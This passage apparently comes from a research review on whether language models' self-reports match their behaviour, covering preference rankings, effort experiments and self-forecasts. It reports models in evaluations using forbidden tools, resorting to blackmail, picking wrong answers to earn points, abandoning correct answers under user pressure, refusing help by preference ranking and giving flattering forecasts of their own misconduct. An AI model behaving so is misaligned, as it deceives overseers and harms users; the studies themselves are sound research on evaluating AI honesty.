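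The model could apparently answer by thinking about the dish, much as Evans's method recommends, but couldn't state the general rule. The training may instead have mostly suppressed certain words. The model also became much less likely to mention the five ingredients when describing what professional chefs use, and a model that has trouble producing the word "butter" can't easily say it avoids butter. Wang and colleagues trained models to gamble only when a narrow trigger appeared, and these models learned to do so but couldn't report it either. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary self-reports about hidden behaviour.

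### Reports after a second change

A developer also needs to know whether a model's reports stay accurate when later training changes its preferences again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. They first fine-tuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made them harmful in many unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A second round of fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code partly reversed the effect.

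At each stage, the researchers tested dispositions much broader than a preference about washing machines. They scored the models' replies to provocative prompts, asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful options in imagined situations, and had the models rate themselves on traits such as honesty. Across 15 versions of the models, the harmfulness of the replies correlated at 0.79 with the self-ratings and 0.90 with the stated choices.

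The averages for the trivia-trained models look less reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second round of training reduced harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43, but the self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14 and the preference for harmful options from 0.92 to 0.09. The models' descriptions of themselves had improved much more than their behaviour. The problem was mainly in the two smaller versions, since the harmfulness of the full GPT-4.1 fell from 0.80 to 0.18. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how much the second round of training had helped.

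### Reporting a preference without describing the mechanism

Even if a model's preference for loud machines produces both its choice of B and the +60 it reports for noise, that would not show that the model had examined its own workings. Singh and colleagues compare such cases to a model that labels a film review as positive. The label depends on the model's internal representation of the review, but producing it would not normally be called introspection. They reserve introspection in the strong sense for a second-order process, in which one computation takes a representation of another computation as input.

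If the stored preference determines both the model's choice and the number it reports, a developer can learn what the model prefers without a second-order process. The model's reports would then meet the bridging condition for this narrow range of choices.

When a model reports its weights, it describes how much each attribute matters across many choices, not the steps that led to any one of them. The researchers do ask "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions" in making a decision, which sounds like a request for a process report. But the model makes no decision in that conversation, and the researchers check its answer, such as how much noise matters to Gregor, against the pattern in many other choices. Logistic regression would find the same weights in any two models that made the same choices, even if one added up scores and the other compared attributes one at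 a time. A model that said "I multiplied each value by its weight and added the results" would be making a process report, and it could be as wrong about that as Claude was about carrying the 1.

People also seem to know how much each factor matters to their choices better than they know what method they use to choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then described how they had chosen. The weights they reported and the weights inferred from their choices had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had expected 0.44 for homes. But 35 to 47 percent of participants correctly identified their method, such as choosing by a single attribute or counting the advantages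 of each option, compared with about 17 percent expected from random guessing. The contrast is only suggestive, because a correlation and a percentage of fully correct answers are not directly comparable.

Unlike the models, these participants had watched themselves choose. To test whether that explained their accuracy, the researchers showed all of a person's choices to someone else and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own weights that they don't learn from watching their own choices.

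The objection is partly right, because knowing someone's weights reveals something about why they chose as they did. Machine B's noise level adds 40 points to its lead over A, its smaller capacity adds 8, and its higher price subtracts 25, so anyone who knows Gregor's weights can work out that noise decided his choice. An accurate attitude report can explain a choice this way when the choice came from the attitude, but it won't reveal influences that aren't preferences, such as the position of the stockings on the table.

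### Whether Gregor's taste is a goal

The washing-machine preference belongs to Gregor, a fictional man the prompt tells the model to imagine being. The model may have learned a fact about Gregor and used it both to choose for him and to describe him. Its description would then be based on what drives the choice, but it would hardly be self-knowledge. Knowledge of a character is closer to self-knowledge if the assistant is itself a character that the network has learned to play, as Marks and colleagues propose. In the risk experiments, the models answered for themselves rather than for an invented shopper.

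Even so, a preference for loud washing machines is at best a very small goal. It is stable, since it extends to machines the model hasn't seen, and it responds to differences between them. But nobody checked whether the model would give it up after hearing a good argument against it, or do anything to satisfy it beyond answering "A" or "B". The experiments show that a model can report a preference nobody described to it, but they don't show that when an assistant says it values honesty, its report has the same kind of source.

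Models may be worse at conveying values they already have than values given to them in an explicit policy. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) asked ten models to describe themselves, then gave the descriptions to other models as instructions. On average, the readers' choices on 110 questions did not move closer to the writer's. A separate test first gave the writer an explicit policy about what to prefer. The writer's self-description then moved other models' choices closer to its own by 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as the policy text itself did (0.198).

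The comparison isn't quite fair, because the writer had the policy in its prompt and could paraphrase it. Babu and colleagues also note that an accurate description may not enable another model to reproduce the behaviour. Even so, if a model correctly reports a preference from recent fine-tuning, a developer would need separate evidence before trusting its reports about the values it had before that training.

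## Models that rank what they prefer and what the ranking predicts

Experimenters did not instill most of the values that developers want to know about. To study these values, researchers have a model choose one option from each of hundreds or thousands of pairs, and they combine the choices into a ranking. The rankings are often very consistent, but whether they describe goals depends on what else the model does differently for the options it ranks highly.

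### From paired choices to a ranking

Suppose researchers test the charity assistant's preferences among the children's charity A, the guide-dog charity B and a new one, C, which restores steam trains. They ask it to choose between the charities in each pair 100 times, swapping the order half the time so that any habit of naming the first option cancels out. The assistant picks A over B 80 times and B over C 75 times.

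The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for such data, gives each option a score θ and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The difference between two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of A over B are 80 to 20, so A scores ln 4, or about 1.4, more than B. The odds of B over C are 75 to 25, so B scores ln 3, or about 1.1, more than C. If C's score is 0, B's is 1.1 and A's is 2.5. The scores also predict a choice that wasn't used to calculate them. The odds of A over C should be 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so the assistant should pick A about 92 times in 100. If it picks A only 60 times, no set of scores fits all its choices.

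Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this kind of check on seven models with a closely related method in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had the models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of a given nationality or passing a policy, and held back 5 percent of the pairs. Scores fitted to the rest predicted 94 percent of the held-back choices on average.

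A ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, such cycles were too strong to be random noise around one ranking.

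Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each internally consistent. For the car dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of one ranking in Gemma 4 31B and almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. If they are right, "I prefer A" could be true of the ranking behind one answer but false of the ranking behind the next. But they got similar results for questions of fact. When a small model, OLMo 3 7B, judged which of two US cities is larger, the method also found almost five rankings. Those rankings presumably don't reflect different values, so a mixture of rankings is not enough to show that a model has several sets of values.

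### Advice that follows the ranking

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what rankings predict. It used five frontier models and 72 possible recipients of donations, but names neither the models nor the recipients. Each model chose between all 2,556 pairs of recipients five times, and also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. When the researchers asked for alphabetical order instead, the models gave it almost perfectly, and it was unrelated to their order of preference.

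In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

The prompts explain much of this agreement. To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". The lottery winner's question is almost the same, and the request to divide the larger sum asked the model to give more money to "more useful" recipients. A model could answer all three by making one judgement about the recipients, much as Byrne finds out what he wants by considering what is desirable. That would be a good reason to trust a model's stated preference as a guide to its advice, but advice is about as close to a stated preference as a model's other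 outputs can get.

The rankings also predicted refusals. The models often declined to advise the lottery winner, so for the main results the researchers used prompts that made the models start with a compliant phrase. In another run, the researchers dropped the phrase and repeated each question until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told the models to treat recipients differently, and an ordinary user would have no way of noticing that they did.

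The researchers also tested whether the models answered more accurately when a recipient they preferred would benefit. A user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage and promised that, if the answer was correct, they would donate the prize to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they ranked higher, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

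That model also more often refused to answer when the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low, and in those cases it was more likely to object that helping would be cheating. But helping would have been just as much cheating for a recipient it ranked high. The model's ranking predicted its refusals better than its explanation did. As in the stocking study, the attitude report was informative but the process report was poor.

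Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on longer tasks, in which the models worked as agents with a web browser and other tools. They compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, on 53 general research tasks and 16 hacking challenges. With 400 attempts per group at the hacking challenges, chance could produce a difference of a few percentage points, so an effect as small as the one on the reading questions would not have shown up.

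### A prize that made no difference

Zhou and Ackerman looked for effects on effort in tasks where quality can vary more. Their seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's text won a competition. The researchers took these outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of that model's own ranking. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of its list for animals and saving one cockroach near the bottom.

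Three other models judged each pair of texts without knowing about the prizes. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger difference in score between the two outcomes did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

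Without a control, this result could also be explained by judges who can't tell a good essay from a slightly better one, or by models that always write as well as they can. So the researchers kept the tasks and the competition, fixed the prize as funding for a children's hospital, and added an instruction to try as hard as possible to one of the two prompts. Texts written with this instruction won 76.8 percent of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore write better than they normally did, and the judges could tell. The instruction made incident reports 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred prize made them less than two words longer. Texts written for a preferred prize won only 48.6 percent of the time against texts from the ordinary prompt that had lost to the instruction.

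The instruction to try hard doesn't rule out every explanation, because it asks for better writing directly. A prize only gives a reason to write better, and a model might not make the connection or might not believe in the sponsor. To test whether the models noticed the prize, Zhou and Ackerman also offered harmful prizes and compared the results with a competition that had no prize. Texts written for a harmful prize won only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models responded to what winning would pay for. But the researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The worse writing may have been a partial refusal, unrelated to the rankings.

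### A verdict, a motive or a habit of answering

Someone who says she prefers A usually means that she thinks A is better and is at least slightly inclined to do something for it. But people can think something is better without being inclined to act, like the dental patient who had no desire to floss. A figure-skating judge can likewise rank the skaters sincerely without caring who wins. Her ranking will predict the marks she gives and which skater she tells a friend to watch, but she won't stay late to help the best one practise.

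A model may be in the judge's position. If so, "I prefer A" is a true report of how the model evaluates A but a false report of what motivates it. This would explain why the rankings predict advice well and effort poorly, since giving advice mostly consists of stating an evaluation. It also fits what the researchers asked, at least in the study by Slama and colleagues, who asked about impact on the world and did not mention what the model wanted.

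The word "evaluation" may overstate what the models do. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from training text. If the word "children" makes a model more likely to name a charity in answer to any question about charities, its answers will be consistent even if it hasn't judged the charities. The rankings in the prize experiment are some evidence against this, because they almost always put saving more members of a group above saving fewer, which requires attention to the numbers. A better test would be to tell the assistant that charity A already has more money than it can spend. If the assistant then ranked A lower and recommended it less, its preference would be more than a learned association.

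The opposite view is that the models have motives, but training stops them from acting on those motives. A surgeon may operate just as carefully on a patient she dislikes, because her job requires it. Slama and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful might have a similar effect. The instruction to try hard can't settle this, since a surgeon with strong preferences would also take extra care if asked. If the comparison is right, preferences should matter more when nobody has told the model what to do, as when an agent with a spare hour can choose which charity's accounts to check.

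Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right if the concern is that a model will secretly work harder for causes it favours. But an assistant that ranks people's lives by nationality could still do harm just by making recommendations. The result also makes reports of desirable preferences less valuable. If ranking an outcome highly doesn't make a model work harder for it, a model that ranks honesty first may not try any harder to be honest than one that ranks it in the middle.

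### Tasks that models say they want to do

Models may report how much they like a task more accurately than how much a distant outcome motivates them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion got a low one. In separate conversations, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. The models tended to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model picked the same task both times the researchers offered a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average.

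This is the best evidence that stated preferences affect what models do. The researchers stopped each trial as soon as the model named a task, so no model had to carry out its choice, but the prompt gave each model strong reason to expect that it would have to.

The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work (0.33) and with the effort it showed, as scored by another model (0.31). These figures are harder to interpret because the tasks differed in difficulty. If a model rates a task low because it can't do the task, its work will also be poor, so the rating may partly be a forecast of its performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

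Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence before the task. Encouragement or a promise of 1,000 dollars reliably raised the models' ratings but improved their work only in some cases. Sentences describing the task as futile lowered both the ratings and the quality of the work. However, one of these included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

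Some of the ratings seem to reflect what people would want to do. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they couldn't do. Survey participants in the same study expected that a typical human would be keen to do this and that an AI system would not. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what participants expected of humans.

When a model chooses between two tasks or recommends one of two charities, it is again comparing options it has already rated. So far, stated preferences predict such comparisons fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how hard a model will work when it has only one task.

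### How the wording changes the gap

The ranking experiments pressed models to choose. Slama and colleagues acknowledged in their prompt that preferences can be subjective but asked for a selection anyway. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much this matters. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then derived a second ranking of the same values from each model's choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

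When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose in most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, although its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When the researchers also allowed the neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

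A model with no view on whether privacy matters more than justice will still name one if forced to choose. Such answers add noise to the ranking, and leaving them out keeps the clear preferences. The correlation dropped in the last condition because many models answered "depends" so often that too few choices remained to rank anything, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their values. "Depends" may have been the best answer, since whether privacy outweighs justice does depend on the case. A developer who wants to compare an assistant's words with its actions should let it decline to rank two values, and count only the preferences it states when it has that option.

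Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking of its values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and it did so for every Claude model they tested.

### Preferences inferred from decisions and games

Researchers can also infer a model's values from its decisions and then ask it to describe them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical decisions with three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning. The models estimated the chance that a patient had an illness and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model puts the chance at 20 percent and diagnoses the illness rather than ruling it out. It is then treating a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because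 diagnosing is four times as likely to be wrong as ruling the illness out.

The costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred in this way matched 61 to 82 percent of a model's decisions. The costs that the models stated matched 24 to 60 percent, and the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference almost disappeared when the model stated its costs for a particular patient. A doctor might also find it easier to weigh the two errors for one patient than to give a general ratio.

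Preferences inferred from behaviour don't always extend to new situations either. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) ranked over 3,000 values for each model by which ones its replies to chat questions expressed. The rankings correctly predicted 62 to 88 percent of held-out comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers then rewrote requests that a model might or might not refuse so that they appealed to its highest-ranked values. In most cases, this didn't change whether the model refused.

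*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' isolated choices with their choices in games. Three models took fifteen tests of generosity and environmental concern, making single decisions such as how to divide money. They also played three games in which their moves affected their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to these three outcomes, separately for the tests and the games.

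In the tests, all three models gave about as much weight to the partner's earnings as to their own. In every game, the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero, and the environment also counted for less than in the tests. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. The games may also have encouraged selfishness because the partner was a script whose rule the prompt disclosed, so keeping money from it hurt nobody, and because even a generous person may play a game to win. But the models shared in the tests, where keeping the money would have hurt nobody either.

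Estimates from one game did help to predict a model's moves in another, generally at least as well as assuming the model would perfectly pursue the priorities in its prompt. Abels and colleagues had told the models what to care about for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence about the values models have without an assigned persona. Still, a developer who wants to know how an agent will manage a shared budget would probably learn more by watching it manage a different shared budget than by giving it a test of generosity.

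## Models asked to forecast their own behaviour

A developer who can't watch a model in every situation could ask it what it would do. Researchers can check this behaviour forecast by putting the model in the situation and counting how often it behaves as predicted. Models can learn to predict one of their own short answers fairly well, but they are poor at estimating how often they would do something across many situations.

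### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model sees "Near the summits of Mount" and has to give the second character of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether its reply would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then checked the predictions by giving the models the actual prompts in separate conversations.

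Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To test whether the examples alone explained this, the researchers trained other models on the same examples. One of these, Llama 70B, predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly only 36.6 percent of the time. When they trained both models on examples of Llama's behaviour instead, Llama scored 48.5 percent and GPT-4o 31.8 percent, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. After the first 10,000 examples, further training hardly improved a model's predictions of another model's behaviour.

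Llama also learned to estimate odds. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70 percent of the time. Training reduced Llama's average error on such estimates from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while another model trained on Llama's record of behaviour had an error of 21.3.

In the experiment most relevant to grounding, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself, but the training also changed how it answered other prompts. Its forecasts then matched its new answers 35.4 percent of the time and its old ones 21.7 percent, whereas forecasts based on a memorised self-description would have stayed the same.

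The models failed to predict their own behaviour when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour on this task with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

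Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then reading off the second letter. This is feasible for one word but not for a story. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give a model information that an outsider lacks, but point out that it doesn't require one part of the model to monitor another. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Looking Inward* also makes the more modest claim, replacing the earlier version's "evidence for introspection" with "evidence for privileged access".

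Self-simulation resembles Evans's method, since the model finds out what it would answer by considering the question. As Binder and colleagues admit, self-simulation is of little practical use here, because anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a sentence can give it the sentence.

### Whether a near-twin could do as well

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself best even without special access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The study compared the probabilities a model gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one grammatical, and separately asked the model which was better English. If the models had special access, each one's answers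 should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. A second experiment on predicting words had the same result.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and judging grammar is a different task. But Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so each model's greater similarity to itself could explain part of the gap in accuracy between them. In a Transformer Circuits Thread study, Lindsey concludes from both sets of results that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that nobody has shown them to be aware of their own processing. For a developer, it hardly matters whether a similar model could make the same forecast, as long as the forecast is right and changes when the model does.

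Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how their answers would change if the prompt were different. Each model predicted changes in its own answers no better than the other model did after training on the same data. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. The outside models came from different model families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

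### Predicting how often

Developers usually want forecasts of something broader than the next word, such as how often an assistant will lie to donors. Blandfort and Pawar tested such forecasts in nine evaluations. Four used questions with text answers to measure the models' knowledge, whether they abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, whether they chose a wrong answer that earned more points, and whether an applicant's age, sex or race affected their decisions. In the other five, models could use a forbidden tool under pressure, break an airline's rules for a customer, hand a customer over to a human, lie under pressure, or resort to blackmail and similar harm. The twelve models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with and without reasoning.

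Each evaluation covered a range of conditions. For giving in to users, the conditions were academic subjects, and a model might forecast that it would abandon 10 percent of its correct answers in history and 30 percent in physics. The researchers correlated these forecasts with how often the model gave in. The score therefore measures whether a model can predict in which subjects it is more likely to give in. A model that forecasts 0 percent for every subject scores zero, even if it rarely gives in.

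A rate measured on 20 questions is only approximate, which limits how well any forecast can match it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would achieve. It is the square root of the correlation expected between two rounds of the same measurement, so an expected correlation of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. They left out cases where the measurements were too noisy to be useful.

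They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

Model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56 percent of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The actual share ranged from about 4 percent for knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules.

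| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its forecast about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its forecast about itself, after seeing part of its own record | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast about it, from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
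| Its forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 is probably due in part to averaging, since the errors of several forecasters partly cancel out. In a comparison without averaging, each model's forecasts correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The 0.53 shows how alike the models are, but a developer could obtain such a figure only for situations in which someone had already tested other models.

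The results on demographic bias are especially informative because about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models saw everything they would later have to decide on. Yet their forecasts about themselves and about AI agents in general were equally good, at 0.26. On tasks with long interactions, the models saw only the opening situation, so poor forecasts may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting how a long exchange will go.

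*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) offers an explanation. People have years of experience of their own behaviour, but a model's pretraining text was written before the model existed, so it can't describe what that model does. Post-training gives the model little reason to learn how it behaves. The pretraining text does contain many descriptions of AI assistants, and a model that relied on those would produce roughly the pattern in the table.

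### Flattery, scale and training

Asking models about themselves clearly lowered their forecasts for behaviours that count against them, by an average of 0.15 compared with their forecasts for AI agents in general. For example, a model that expects AI agents to break a rule 40 times in 100 might say 25 for itself. Models gave higher numbers for themselves when forecasting how many questions they would answer correctly, so they weren't simply lowering every forecast about themselves.

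A more flattering forecast can be the more accurate one. The models overestimated how often AI agents in general would choose wrong answers to earn points by 31 percentage points, but underestimated how often they would do so themselves by only 2. They underestimated the use of forbidden tools by 42 percentage points for themselves and 35 for AI agents in general. Because the error in self-forecasts varies this much between behaviours, a developer can't correct them by adding 15 points.

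Describing the bad behaviour more explicitly made some forecasts worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 percent of the time, but its prediction fell to 0 when the question spelled out what the test measured. To test whether models were hiding what they knew, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing topics. They asked how many behaviours on a list the model would engage in, without asking which, and compared the answers for lists with and without the sensitive item to get an estimate for that item. These estimates did not predict behaviour either, though the researchers can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

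More capable models were not clearly better at forecasting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for forecasts from a description was 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so frontier models could still be modestly better. When reasoning made frontier models better at predicting themselves from the exact questions, it also made them better at predicting AI agents in general.

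Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own answers. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour. The shift was 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. A forecast could therefore partly describe the model as it was before training, and retraining on new measurements may change the behaviour again.

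Blandfort and Pawar then repeated Binder's training on single answers. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its forecasts of how often it would do things only went from 0.18 to 0.19. The two abilities therefore seem largely separate. They suggest that the network represents its next answer while it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect that representation to the report. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any one of them.

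Models trained only on examples of choices can sometimes report the preferences behind those choices. A preference for loud washing machines, for example, affects every choice of machine, so the network may represent it each time. But how often a model gives in to users depends on its knowledge, the wording and many other things, so there may be no single internal state that corresponds to it.

### Traits that models claim and traits that others see

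Personality questionnaires ask for even broader self-descriptions, but those written for people may not suit models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

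The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and even that could be due to chance with so few models. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious (0.63). A model can therefore describe itself the same way every time and still be wrong about how it compares with other models.

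*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared what 25 models said about their advice with the advice they gave. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of a scale of impulsiveness, agreeing for example that people should think before acting. Yet in dilemmas on which people disagreed, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison has limits, because half the dilemmas and the middle of a rating scale aren't strictly comparable, and the researchers had told the models to commit to one option. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice. The models' advice about charities matched their own rankings of charities much more closely, perhaps because the rankings and the advice concerned the same charities, while the impulsiveness ratings concerned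 general maxims.

Specific questions also predict people's behaviour better than broad ones. Broad traits rarely correlate with particular behaviours at more than about 0.20, whereas intentions to do a particular thing reach about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about both broad traits and specific behaviour, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a card game. The models' answers about broad traits did not predict their behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in tests of risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure.

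When the task was moved to a new conversation, the correlation for honesty, tested through the confidence that models expressed in their answers, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The correlation for giving in to pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models had described themselves fairly similarly in both settings, but they behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the context window. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks as a whole.

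### When "I would not" is a decision

An agentialist can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of self-report. The researchers asked models for forecasts, but agentialists claim authority for avowals, which are statements that express a decision, such as Anscombe's "I am going to bed at midnight."

The reply works well for some of the nine evaluations. Nobody decides to abandon 30 percent of their correct physics answers or to unknowingly favour applicants of a certain age. These tendencies are like Nick's habit of throwing salt, and failing to predict them is weak evidence about whether a model knows what it intends. But an agent can decide not to lie, use a forbidden tool or blackmail someone. When a model says it would not do these things, it could be predicting its behaviour or stating a decision.

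Blandfort and Pawar found signs that models asked to forecast their own behaviour often state a policy instead. They kept the description of a situation the same and changed only whether the final question was about "you" or about AI assistants. When it was about "you", 72 percent of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent for assistants. They think "would you" invites a statement of policy, while the other question invites an estimate. Similarly, a cashier asked on how many of 100 shifts she would steal from the till will say none without calculating the odds. Some of the flattering shift may therefore come from models stating a policy rather than making an estimate.

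If so, a developer needs to know whether the policy controls what the model does. The models said they would never use forbidden tools, but those whose behaviour varied enough to score used them in roughly 40 percent of cases. The agentialist can use Chalmers's view to answer that the agent under pressure had never made the resolution, because it was in a different conversation. But then the developer learns little from an interview about the conversations in which the model will work.

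An avowal may have more effect within one conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the questionnaire changed how models later responded to social pressure, as McGeer might expect of speakers who try to live up to their words. But the questions may have caused the change, because they described a way of behaving and models tended to adopt whatever the questions described. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the questions and replacing the model's recorded answers with opposite ones. If behaviour followed the substituted answers, the answers would be having an effect of their own.

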